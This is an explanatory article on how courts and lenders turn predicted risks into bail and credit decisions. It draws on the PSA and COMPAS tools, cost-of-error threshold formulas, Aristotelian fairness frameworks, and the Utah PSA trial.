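# Setting risk thresholds for bail, credit and similar automated decisions

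## From a predicted risk to a decision about a person

Courts, lenders and public agencies make many decisions that depend on outcomes they cannot yet know. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial does not know whether the defendant will return to court, and a bank does not know whether an applicant will repay. Many institutions now use a statistical model to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, then apply a rule to that estimate. The estimate, a number between 0 and 1, is the *predicted risk*. The *threshold* is the predicted risk above which the decision changes, from release to detention or from approval to refusal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the two standard examples: a bank that refuses every applicant at high risk of default, and a court that detains every defendant at high risk of violent crime.

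A model estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court, or a borrower to default, from how often past people with similar records did so. A decision rule sets how high that chance must be to justify detention or a refusal of credit, which past records do not show. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) summarizes the sequence as "Data → Prediction → Decision". In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) also separate these stages, and they regard the choice of threshold as normative, meaning that it rests on values. One choice they list is whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than other crimes.

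### A bail case and a loan application

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for theft. He has no convictions and no other pending charge, but last year he missed a hearing in a case that the prosecutor later dropped. The court uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool for American pretrial hearings. According to *How the PSA Works*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organisation that supports the tool, the PSA uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

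In the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PSA Scoring Grids*, one missed hearing in the past two years adds 2 points for failure to appear and 1 point for new arrest. Nothing else in this man's record adds points. His 2 points convert to a score of 3 on the failure-to-appear scale, and his 1 point converts to a score of 2 on the new-arrest scale. He has no violence flag.

To turn a score of 3 into a probability, the court has to look at how often earlier defendants with the same score missed a hearing after release. If 20 out of every 100 did (an invented figure), the man's predicted risk of missing court is 0.20.

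The PSA supplies the scores, and a local policy matches them to conditions of release. APPR tells each local system to write this policy, called a Release Conditions Matrix, before it starts using the tool. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes an earlier arrangement of the same kind, in which a separate framework determines the recommendation from the scores. Two counties can therefore give this man identical scores and recommend different conditions. The judge still decides, and may know things that the tool's inputs leave out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. They also mention fatigue and the defendant's demeanour, which can sway a judge but carry little information. A judge may also care about deterrence or retribution, which are not predictions about the defendant.

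APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to merge the PSA's three results into one score. To merge them, someone would have to decide how much a missed hearing should count relative to a violent arrest, and that value judgement would look like part of a measurement.

A loan decision works the same way. A woman applies for $10,000. The lender records her income, debts and payment history, and a model fitted to data on earlier borrowers predicts that her risk of default is 0.08. A lender with a threshold of 0.10 approves her, while one with a threshold of 0.05 refuses her, because the two lenders accept different levels of risk even though they agree on hers. Many lenders instead use a credit score, where a high number means low risk, so they refuse applicants who score below the threshold. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, uses this kind of threshold in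 its online lending example.

Much of the research on fairness in prediction uses data from another tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe (now Equivant) developed. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail and the software turns their answers into scores, including one for reoffending and one for violent reoffending. COMPAS reports each risk score as a decile from 1 to 10, and the maker's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) labels 1–4 low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

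A decile ranks a defendant's risk relative to a comparison group. A defendant with a 4 looks less risky than about 60% of the group, but the decile doesn't show how risky the group is. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* warns that in a comparison group of highly violent offenders, a low decile would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. Northpointe developed its pretrial scale on 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). A court elsewhere that wants to apply a risk threshold of, say, 0.30 therefore has to work out which decile corresponds to that risk among its own defendants.

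Both tools also have built-in thresholds. The PSA's violence flag appears starting at 4 raw points, and the word "high" appears on a COMPAS report starting at decile 8. Someone other than the judge has already chosen these cutoffs.

These tools are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods. The PSA's weights seem to come from a logistic regression (a standard formula for estimating probabilities), rounded to whole numbers. They found only one working system that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

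### One hundred people and two kinds of error

Imagine that a court releases 100 defendants and waits to see whom the police arrest again. The numbers are invented.

| Predicted risk | People | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 75 |

This model has good *calibration*. Of the 30 people with a predicted risk of 20%, 6 (20%) have a new arrest, and the predicted and actual rates also match in the other rows. But we can't tell from good calibration which 6 of the 30 those will be.

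Now suppose the court had detained everyone with a predicted risk above 0.30. It would have held the 30 people in the 0.40 and 0.70 rows. Fifteen of them would have had a new arrest. The other 15 would not, and they are the *false positives*: people whom the court detains although they would not have reoffended. Among the 70 people whom the court releases, 10 have a new arrest, and these are the *false negatives*. In lending, a false positive is an applicant whom the bank refuses but who would have repaid, and a false negative is a borrower who defaults. (Some lending research reverses the labels. For the Philadelphia Fed the "positive" outcome is repayment, so its false positives are borrowers who default.)

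Other thresholds, applied to the same 100 people and the same predictions, give other mixtures of error:

| Rule | People in detention | False positives | False negatives | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain above 0.15 | 60 | 39 | 4 | 57 |
| Detain above 0.30 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Detain above 0.50 | 10 | 3 | 18 | 79 |
| Detain nobody | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 |

Choosing the rule with the most correct decisions means treating a needless detention and a new crime as equally bad, which few people believe. Detaining nobody also ties with detaining 30 people in the column of correct decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

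The same hidden assumption underlies the machine learning habit of treating any probability of 0.5 or more as a "yes". *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* describes this as a convention with no clear principle behind it, well motivated only when both errors do equal harm and the model is correctly specified. In the paper's medical example, American guidelines for women at risk of breast cancer recommend annual surveillance below a predicted probability of 0.017 and some form of preventive treatment above it. The paper calls it curious that this figure stays the same whatever the patient's age and other illnesses, since both may change how much harm an error does. A threshold that varied with such features would be a *context-dependent threshold*. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that the threshold can be calculated once someone has put values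 on the possible outcomes.

Real courts never have all the data in the first table, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. Courts therefore have the least evidence about the people the rule affects most.

Published tests of these tools also tend to measure how well the scores rank people, but a threshold needs accurate probabilities. The usual statistic is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model doubled every probability in the first table except the highest, and raised that one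 to 0.90, the AUC would not change, but a threshold of 0.30 would now include the 30 people whose true risk is 0.20. Checking calibration would reveal the error, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it.

### The treatment function

A threshold is only one way to get from a prediction to a decision. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl give a more general account in *What Is Fairness?* (2025, first circulated as a preprint in 2022). They begin with Aristotle's principle that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. The principle gives no guidance until somebody says in what respect people are equal. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that democrats take citizenship as the mark of a person's worth, oligarchs wealth, and aristocrats excellence, so all of them can follow the principle and still hand out different shares.

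In an automated decision, the *treatment function* *s* determines a person's treatment *t* from *m*, their standing in whatever respect is relevant to the task, so *t* = *s*(*m*). *What Is Fairness?* distinguishes three forms of treatment. Arithmetic treatment gives everyone the same *t*, whatever their *m*. Proportional treatment, which Aristotle called geometric, keeps the ratios equal, so someone with twice the *m* gets twice the *t*. Monotonic treatment requires only that *t* never decrease as *m* increases. If a court wants two defendants with predicted risks of 0.10 and 0.20 to check in with a pretrial officer, both report equally often under arithmetic treatment, while the second reports twice as often as the first under proportional treatment and at least as often under monotonic treatment.

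A threshold rule never treats a higher-risk person more leniently than a lower-risk one, but it doesn't scale the treatment to the risk. With a threshold of 0.30, a court jails defendants at 0.31 and 0.90 alike and releases a defendant at 0.29. This is somewhat at odds with the principle of treating unequal cases unequally. For detention, there is a reasonable justification, since a court can only detain a defendant or release them. The justification is weaker for conditions of release, which can range from a text reminder to close supervision, and for loans, where the bank can vary the interest rate or the amount.

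Bothmann, Peters and Bischl want the people who design such a system to answer three normative questions before they use any model:

1. What makes two people equal for the purposes of this decision?
2. How should the treatment change as people differ in that respect?
3. Which attributes, such as race or sex, are protected, so that the decision should disregard their effects?

Bothmann and colleagues answer the last of these by estimating what the outcomes would be in a fictitious world where the protected attributes have no causal effect. But a decision can be unfair even when protected attributes play no part in it. If a bank approves one of two applicants who are equal in every respect it has declared relevant, and refuses the other, it has treated equals unequally even if they share the same race and sex. Bothmann and colleagues also argue that good prediction is necessary for fairness,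 against the common view that the two conflict. If a model gives two equally risky defendants predictions of 0.25 and 0.35, for example, a court that applies a threshold of 0.30 consistently will jail only the second.

The paper's name for *m* varies between versions. Some use "worthiness", while the 2024 text uses "task-specific merit", which the follow-up *Privilege Scores* (2025) keeps. In *Privilege Scores*, merit is the probability of the outcome with the effects of any protected attributes removed, so the word implies no praise or blame.

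People who agree that merit should rest on a prediction still have to choose what to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) examines a system that in effect recommends supervised release when a defendant's risk of missing court exceeds a threshold. That risk is estimated for release without supervision, so it may be a poor guide to whom supervision would help. Suppose supervision would lower one defendant's risk from 0.60 to 0.58 and another's from 0.35 to 0.15. A risk threshold of 0.50 assigns supervision to the first defendant, although it would help the second much more. The paper considers applying the threshold instead to how much supervision would reduce the risk. For detention, the two approaches give nearly the same results, because a person in jail has little chance to miss a hearing, so the reduction in risk is about as large as the risk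 itself.

In *What Is Fairness?*, merit can also depend on both a prediction and something the court or bank already knows, such as the probability of reoffending and the type of crime. Suppose two defendants each have a predicted risk of 0.20, but one is charged with shoplifting and the other with armed robbery. If merit is predicted risk alone, they are equals, and a court that releases one must release the other. But if merit also includes the type of crime, the court can release the first and detain the second without violating Aristotle's principle, because they are not equals. Similarly, if merit includes the size of the loan, a bank can treat two applicants differently even when they are equally likely to default.

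The framework therefore allows thresholds that depend on context, but it cannot justify any particular one. A court could include hair colour in its definition of merit and still apply its rule consistently. Anyone who wants the threshold to depend on the charge or the loan amount has to give a reason, and the most obvious is that a mistake does more harm in some cases than in others.

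## Calculating the threshold from the costs of error

Anyone who can put numbers on the harm of each mistake can calculate a threshold. For a bail decision, the calculation needs the defendant's predicted risk *p*, the harm *H* that a new crime would do, and the cost *K* of detaining the defendant. *H* and *K* can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one, because only their ratio affects the threshold. Suppose that *K* is 20 and *H* is 100, so one new crime is as bad as five detentions. (These figures are invented, and finding defensible ones is a hard problem in its own right.)

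### Two formulas

If the court releases a defendant, a new crime happens with probability *p*, so the expected harm is *pH*. At a predicted risk of 0.25, that is 0.25 × 100 = 25. If the court detains the defendant, assume for now that no crime can happen, so the only cost is *K*, or 20. Detention then does less harm than release when

*pH > K*, or equivalently *p > K/H*.

The threshold is 20/100 = 0.20. For a crime that does half as much harm (*H* = 50), it rises to 20/50 = 0.40.

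Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, derive this rule for pretrial detention. They combine the two costs into one constant *c*, the cost of a detention in units of crime prevented, which equals *K/H*. They assume that all violent crimes are equally costly and that detention costs the same for every defendant. The derivation does not require either assumption, they write, but individual costs are often hard to estimate in practice. They call their measure "immediate utility" because it ignores the rule's long-term effects.

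In *K/H*, detention counts as a cost for everyone the court detains. Someone might instead count it only when it was a mistake, on the view that a person who would have committed a crime has no complaint about being in jail. The chance that a detainee would not have offended is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of detention falls to (1 − *p*)*K*. The court should now detain when

*pH > (1 − p)K*, or equivalently *p > K/(K+H)*.

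The usual formula in machine learning sets the threshold at the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. If the two errors are equally costly, the threshold is the conventional 0.5. Petrides and Verbeke (2020) give this formula in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* and credit Elkan with explaining it.

| When detention counts as a cost | Formula | *H* = 100 | *H* = 50 |
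|---|---|---|---|
| For everyone the court detains | *K/H* | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Only for people who would not have offended | *K/(K+H)* | 0.167 | 0.286 |

With *H* = 100, a court that uses *K/H* will detain up to five people to prevent one crime, while a court that uses *K/(K+H)* will detain up to six, because it ignores the cost of detaining the person who would have offended.

The formulas can be checked against the earlier example of 100 people. Of these, 40 had a predicted risk of 0.10, 30 of 0.20, 20 of 0.40 and 10 of 0.70. Detaining everyone above 0.30 means 30 detentions and 10 new arrests among those released. If every detention counts as a cost of 20 and each new arrest stands for a crime with a harm of 100, the total is 30 × 20 + 10 × 100 = 1,600.

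| Rule | Total cost, counting every detention | Total cost, counting only needless detentions |
|---|---|---|
| Detain everybody | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Detain above 0.15 | 1,600 | 1,180 |
| Detain above 0.30 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| Detain above 0.50 | 2,000 | 1,860 |
| Detain nobody | 2,500 | 2,500 |

When every detention counts as a cost, detaining above 0.15 and detaining above 0.30 have the same total cost. The two rules differ only in how they treat the 30 people with a risk of 0.20, which is exactly the threshold. When only needless detentions count, the threshold is 0.167, so detaining those 30 people costs less than releasing them. Detaining above 0.50 produces the most correct decisions but does badly in both columns, and in the first it costs as much as detaining everybody.

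### Whose detention counts as a cost

The two formulas differ only in whether they count a cost for detaining someone who would have offended. Petrides and Verbeke note that any decision problem of this kind can be rewritten so that correct decisions cost nothing, by subtracting their cost from the cost of the corresponding error. If detaining a person who would have offended costs 20 and releasing them costs 100, release is only 80 worse. A false negative is then four times as bad as a false positive, and the threshold is 20/(20 + 80) = 0.20, the same as *K/H*. If detaining that person costs nothing, a false negative is five times as bad, and the threshold is 20/(20 + 100), or about 0.167.

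The choice of formula depends on whether it matters morally if the state jails someone for a crime they would have committed but haven't. With *K* = 20 and *H* = 100, the answer barely changes the threshold. It matters far more when detention is as bad as the crime or worse. Suppose a court considers holding someone for months to prevent a minor theft, with *K* = 200 and *H* = 100. Under *K/H* the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach, so the court never detains. Under *K/(K+H)* the threshold is 0.667, and above it the court would jail a person for months to prevent a theft half as harmful as the jail term, which is hard to defend unless the person deserves jail for a theft they haven't yet committed.

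American law gives a reason to count the harm to everyone, including the detainee. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson interpret the constitutional doctrine on preventive detention as requiring that detention avert more harm than it inflicts. They argue that a court cannot discount the harm to the detainee, because the law also forbids punishment before trial. This supports setting the threshold at *K/H*.

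Many people feel that arrestees are partly to blame for the risk they pose, and Stevenson and Mayson concede that it can seem unjust to give an arrestee's welfare the same weight as that of a person the arrestee has credibly been accused of threatening. They do not resolve this conflict. The intuition concerns what a person has allegedly done already, so it would lower *K* for arrestees in general, including those who would never offend again. It therefore does not quite support *K/(K+H)*, which removes the cost only for people who would commit a future crime.

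A lower *K* for arrestees also needs a defence. Mayson argues in *Dangerous Defendants* that if the state may detain people whenever safety outweighs liberty, the risk that justifies detention should be the same for defendants and everyone else, unless defendants have a weaker claim to liberty. Mayson finds nothing in *United States v. Salerno*, the 1987 Supreme Court decision that upheld preventive detention, to suggest that they do. A court with a threshold of 0.20 should therefore be as willing to jail someone the police have never arrested, but whose risk is 0.25, as a defendant with the same risk. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to explain why an arrest justifies a lower *K* or raise *K* for everybody.

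Some of the cost doesn't depend on this argument, because a jail bed costs the county the same whether or not the person held would have offended. If half of *K* is public expense, which counts for everyone, and the other half is harm that counts only for people who would not have offended, the threshold is 20/110 = 0.182, between the values the two formulas give.

### One threshold on expected harm

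A court that sets its threshold at *K/H*, with *K* = 20, will use 0.20 for a kind of crime with *H* = 100 and 0.40 for one with *H* = 50. Both thresholds apply the same test, whether the expected harm *pH* exceeds 20, so the difference is not a double standard.

Suppose one defendant has a predicted risk of 0.25 of a crime with *H* = 100, so the expected harm is 25 and the court detains them. Another has a higher risk, 0.30, but of a less serious crime with *H* = 50, so the expected harm is 15 and the court releases them. In the terms of *What Is Fairness?*, the treatment is monotonic in expected harm but not in predicted risk. A single probability threshold between 0.25 and 0.30 would instead release the first defendant and detain the second, even though the first has the higher expected harm.

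The harm in this calculation is that of the crime the defendant might commit, which may not resemble the crime in the current charge.

The second defendant's case also depends on the choice of formula. Under *K/(K+H)*, the threshold for *H* = 50 is 0.286, so a person with a risk of 0.30 goes to jail. This formula is equivalent to setting a threshold on the odds of a crime, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *H*, not on expected harm. If two people have the same expected harm, it treats the one with the higher probability of a crime more harshly, because that person is less likely to be a false positive.

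The equivalence also requires *K* to be the same for everyone. If detention would make one defendant lose a job but do no comparable harm to another, the court has to compare each person's expected harm with that person's own *K*. Petrides and Verbeke note that when costs vary from case to case, each case can have its own threshold. Their example is credit card fraud, where an extra security check costs the same small amount each time but a missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction. If a check costs $5, the bank should check a $50 purchase when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.10, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds 0.005. The bank is applying the same standard to both purchases. Lending works on the same principle, with a different formula.

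Expected harm can also combine several risks. Suppose a defendant has a 0.20 chance of missing a hearing (*H* = 10), a 0.15 chance of a new non-violent crime (*H* = 50) and a 0.04 chance of a violent one (*H* = 300). With *K* = 20, the thresholds are 2, 0.40 and 0.067, so none of these risks would justify detention alone. But the expected harms are 2, 7.5 and 12, which add up to 21.5, just above *K*, so a court that adds them up would not release the defendant. The value judgements in this sum are the three figures for *H*, which anyone can read and dispute, whereas those in a merged PSA score, which APPR forbids, are hidden.

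### When detention does not remove the whole risk

So far, detention has prevented every crime. Let *q* be the risk that remains if the court intervenes. Intervening now prevents only the difference between the two risks, and the test becomes

*(p − q)H > K*.

If the intervention halves the risk, then *p − q* is *p*/2 and the threshold doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40 for the crime with *H* = 100 and from 0.40 to 0.80 for the crime with *H* = 50. The first defendant above, with a risk of 0.25 and *H* = 100, should then go free, because intervening prevents an expected harm of only 12.5 at a cost of 20.

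Jail prevents most crimes against the public while it lasts, but the predicted risk often covers a longer period than the detention. If *p* is the chance of an arrest within six months and the court jails the person for one month, detention can prevent only that month's crimes. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk group had a 2.5% chance of an arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of these people for a month each to prevent one such offence. Under *K/H*, that is justified only if a violent offence is more than 40 times as bad as a month in jail.

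Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, does a similar calculation for the whole period before trial. The "number needed to detain" is how many people with a high-risk flag a court must jail to prevent one violent offence, assuming that jail prevents it. Pollanen estimates that current tools flag people who go on to a violent arrest two to six times as often as people who don't. For a tool with a ratio of four, the results depend on how common violent arrests are:

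| Share of released defendants with a violent arrest | Share of flagged people with a violent arrest | Number needed to detain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 6 |
| 3% | 11% | 9 |
| 2% | 8% | 13 |

At a threshold of 0.20, the average flagged person should go free in all three rows, though some flagged people are riskier than average and might still exceed the threshold. If detention prevented only half of the offences, the numbers needed to detain would double.

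A 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, cited by Pollanen, provides some direct evidence on *p − q*. It compared defendants assigned more or less at random to stricter or more lenient judges. It found that releasing borderline defendants, whom some judges would detain and others would release, raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. If violent crime were the only concern, detaining these defendants would be worthwhile only if a violent crime were more than 200 times as bad as a detention. The estimate is an average for borderline cases, so it doesn't apply to the most dangerous defendants, and it leaves out other crimes and missed hearings.

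Detention can also make people more likely to offend after their release, for instance if they lose a job or a home. If that effect is large enough, *q* is higher than *p*, and no value of *H* can justify intervening.

### The triage score

An ordinary risk score estimates only *p*, the risk if the court does nothing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that also accounts for what would happen if the court intervened. The paper applies this score to cash bail, where defendants must put up money to get out of jail, and distinguishes four types of defendant.

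In the table, *c* is the cost of imposing cash bail, *x* is the cost of a new arrest despite bail, and *r* is the regret at imposing bail on someone who would have had no new arrest without it. All costs are relative to that of a new arrest after release without bail, which is 1.

| Type | New arrest if released without bail? | New arrest with cash bail? | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
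| Safe | No | No | *rx* | *c + r* |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | *c + x + r* |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 1 + *rx* | *c* |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 1 | *c + x* |

The cost *c* falls on everyone who gets cash bail, while *r* falls only on those who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The earlier formulas differ because they count *K* in these two ways. If *x* is zero, the table reduces to an ordinary risk threshold, and the court should impose bail when *p* > (*c + r*)/(1 + *r*). This threshold is *K/H* without regret (*r* = 0) and *K/(K+H)* with regret alone (*c* = 0). If instead *r* is zero and *x* is 1, so that a new arrest is equally bad with or without bail, the court should impose bail when *p − q > c*, which is the test from the previous part with *H* set to 1.

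Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because a court makes only one of the two decisions. Imai and colleagues therefore make the costs additive, so the cost attached to what happens under bail can't depend on what would have happened under release. The average cost of a rule then depends only on *p* and *q*, which researchers can estimate. Additivity also produces some odd entries in the table. A court that releases a safe defendant, surely the right decision, still incurs a regret of *rx*, because bail would have ended without an arrest too.

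This makes the regret setting harder to interpret than it looks. When *x* is 1, the rule simplifies to (*p − q*)(1 + *r*) > *c*, so a higher *r* makes bail easier to justify whenever bail lowers the risk, even if the court raised *r* because it worried about needless bail. This happens because *r* also adds to the cost of releasing someone whose arrest bail would have prevented.

### The Utah trial

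Imai and colleagues tested the approach on data from their own randomised trial of the PSA. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah courts quietly rolled out a new way* (2018), Utah judges began receiving PSA reports on May 29, 2018. A legislative committee had urged the courts to stop the change. Utah State Courts' *PSA FAQs* mentions plans for studies in five counties with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. The data in *Triage Score* come from four counties: Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan.

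The study randomly selected the defendants for whom the judge would see a PSA report, and each defendant stayed in the same group after any later arrest. The judges made this first decision on paper, without a hearing. They had the charges, a sworn statement from the arresting officer, and any criminal history they looked up. The analysis covers 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. It reduces the PSA's advice to a yes or no on release without cash bail and compares this with the judge's decision.

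| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA for release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| PSA for release, judge imposed cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA against release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA against release, judge imposed cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation departed from it in about 52% of cases, and nearly nine in ten of those departures were harsher. When the PSA favoured release, judges who saw it imposed cash bail in about 72% of cases, compared with about 80% for judges who did not. Showing judges the PSA raised release without cash bail from about 18% of all cases to about 24%.

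These judges may have had a much lower threshold than the one in Utah's decision framework, or they may have cared about things other than risk, such as the seriousness of the charge. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the raw arrest rates don't show who was right. Among defendants who got cash bail from a judge who had not seen the PSA's advice to release them, 14.0% had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% where both the judge and the PSA favoured release. But the 14.0% was measured under bail, and some of those defendants spent part of the two years in jail.

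Imai and colleagues estimated what would have happened under the other decision by comparing similar defendants who got different decisions. This works only if nothing else that affected the judge's choice was also related to the defendant's risk. That assumption is more plausible here than in most bail studies, because the researchers had the same files as the judges. They also used a language model to turn the officers' statements into numbers they could adjust for. The results could still be biased if those numbers missed something the judges noticed.

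They then worked out which system did better under many combinations of costs. They varied *c* and *x* from 0 to 1, set *r* to 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and repeated the analysis for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests. The answer changed with the assumptions:

- As the cost of bail rises, decisions made with the PSA come out ahead of decisions made without it in more of the combinations. This follows from the fact that judges with the PSA imposed bail less often.
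- Adding a little regret (0.1) also tends to favour the PSA, but the effect weakens as *r* increases, because regret then counts against release as well.
- Raising the cost of a new arrest despite bail generally favours the PSA too. The exception is violent arrests when there is no regret, where it does the opposite.
- For some combinations the data do not show which system is better.

They also searched for the best simple decision rule, a tree with at most two levels of questions. Depending on the costs, this rule would impose cash bail more or less often than the judges did. In the analysis of missed hearings with a regret of 0.1, for example, raising *x* led to a rule with much less cash bail, even though the cost of bail had not changed. A risk score cannot reflect that change because it does not account for what happens after bail.

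The trial therefore does not settle whether the PSA improves decisions. Someone who sees almost no harm in cash bail and someone who thinks it is nearly as bad as a new crime can reasonably disagree about the same data. Imai and colleagues leave decision-makers to weigh these harms, and have not built a triage score for any court to use.

### Limited places and budgets

A threshold based on costs can select more people than the jail has room for. In the group of 100, *K/(K+H)* gives a threshold of 0.167, which selects 60 people. If the jail has 30 places, the court has to raise its threshold to between 0.20 and 0.40, and the 30 people with a risk of 0.20 go free.

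Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that choosing a value for *K/H* is equivalent to choosing what share of defendants to detain. Each share corresponds to one value of *K/H*, which equals the risk of the least risky person the court detains. A court that fills its 30 places with the riskiest people is therefore acting as if *K/H* were between 0.20 and 0.40. Whoever decided the size of the jail in effect set the threshold, perhaps decades ago and for unrelated reasons.

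When crimes differ in harm, the court should give scarce places to the people with the highest expected harm, who may not be those with the highest probability. It can do this by adding an amount *L* to the cost *K* of each detention, and raising *L* until the number of people above the threshold matches the number of places. The threshold for each crime becomes (*K + L*)/*H*. With *K* = 20 and *L* = 10, it rises from 0.20 to 0.30 for the crime with *H* = 100, and from 0.40 to 0.60 for the crime with *H* = 50. *L* is also roughly the value of one more place. If stays differ in length, the court should compare the benefit per day, since one person who stays 60 days takes up as much room as six who stay 10 days each.

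A limit on places can raise the threshold but should never lower it. If the jail had 70 places and the costs justified detaining 60 people, filling the other 10 would mean jailing people with a risk of 0.10, at a cost of 20 each to prevent an expected harm of 10. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) calculate one threshold from the decision-maker's priorities and another from the number of places, and use whichever is higher.

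In their tests on three datasets, the number of available places determined the final threshold in more than 80% of the configurations. That figure depends on the limits and priorities they tested, so it does not estimate how often real agencies run out of places. But it suggests that debating the cost ratio may not change the threshold when places are scarce. With places for 25% of cases, their method still found between 41% and 70% of the people who had the outcome.

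Singh and colleagues assign weights to error *rates* rather than to individual errors. If the false positive rate and the false negative rate get equal weight, and nothing else counts, the best threshold is the overall frequency of the outcome, which is 0.25 in the group of 100. Treating each error as equally bad would give 0.5 instead.

A capacity limit also makes the threshold change from day to day. A court might jail a defendant with a risk of 0.25 on a quiet Tuesday but release the same defendant on the same charge after a busy weekend. This violates Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally. The court could avoid this by setting a threshold high enough for its busiest days, but then on quiet days it would release people it had room and reason to hold.

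An agency offering a service meant to help people should give the scarce places to those with the largest *p − q*, as in the earlier example of supervised release, but it usually doesn't know who they are. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a field trial designed to find out. Johnson County's Mobile Crisis Response Team had a list of 100 people to contact. The researchers drew them from high, medium and low risk tiers, rather than taking the 100 with the highest predicted risk, and kept the team from knowing who was in which tier. They also assigned people at random to the outreach or to a comparison group, so they can tell which tier the outreach helps most.

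## Whether the charge should change the risk that justifies detention

The threshold *K/H* depends on the harm of the crime a defendant might commit if released. A court at a bail hearing does not know what that crime would be, but it knows the charge, so a rule that varies the threshold by "offence type" usually varies it by charge. For example, it might set the threshold at a predicted risk of 0.20 for a defendant charged with robbery and 0.40 for one charged with shoplifting.

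"Offence type" mixes three quantities, and the formula has an obvious place for only two of them.

| Quantity | Example | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the past act | The robbery in the charge | None, unless it gives a reason to lower *K* |
| Seriousness of the feared act | An assault the defendant might commit after release | *H* |
| Probability of the feared act | A 10% chance of that assault before trial | *p* |

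Suppose prosecutors charge a 70-year-old man with killing his business partner thirty years ago. The alleged act is extremely serious, but he may be very unlikely to hurt anyone now. A 22-year-old charged with shoplifting who has three convictions for assault may be much more dangerous. A lower risk threshold for murder charges would make it easier to detain the 70-year-old, which does little to prevent violence if he is the less dangerous of the two.

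Supporters of a lower risk threshold for detention on serious charges can argue that such charges predict more serious future harm, that the public has a greater interest in bringing these cases to trial, or that jail before trial harms a defendant less when a long sentence is likely anyway.

### What the charge predicts

The argument from future harm assumes that people accused of serious crimes tend to commit serious crimes if they offend again. In *Examining the Patterns of Pretrial Rearrest in a Large Southeastern County*, Inkpen, Silver and colleagues (2024) tested whether new arrests resemble the original charge. They used 33,910 jail bookings from 2017 and 2018. In 20,214 of these, the jail released the defendant before the case ended, and the police rearrested the defendant before trial in about a quarter of those.

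| Most serious charge at booking | Releases | New arrest before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | 6,762 | 23% |
| Property | 5,763 | 30% |
| Drug | 3,980 | 23% |
| Public order | 1,816 | 23% |
| Other | 1,893 | 16% |

When defendants were arrested again, the new arrest was for the same type of offence as the original charge in only 39% of cases. Defendants charged with violent offences were also less likely to be arrested again than those charged with property offences.

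Defendants released on violent charges were more likely than others to have a new arrest for violence, however. The study's rounded totals imply rates of about 7% and 4%. The premise is therefore partly right, but a violent charge is a weak predictor of a new violent arrest. Most defendants released on violent charges had no such arrest, and about half of the new violent arrests were of people released on other charges.

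These figures also limit how far the threshold should move. About 32% of new arrests in the violent-charge group were for violence, compared with about 16% among everyone else. If a violent offence does six times as much harm as any other (an invented ratio), the average new arrest in the violent-charge group involves about 1.45 times as much harm as the average new arrest among everyone else. That would justify lowering a threshold on the risk of *any* new arrest by about 30%, for example from 0.20 to 0.14. Even if only violence mattered, the threshold should fall by no more than about half.

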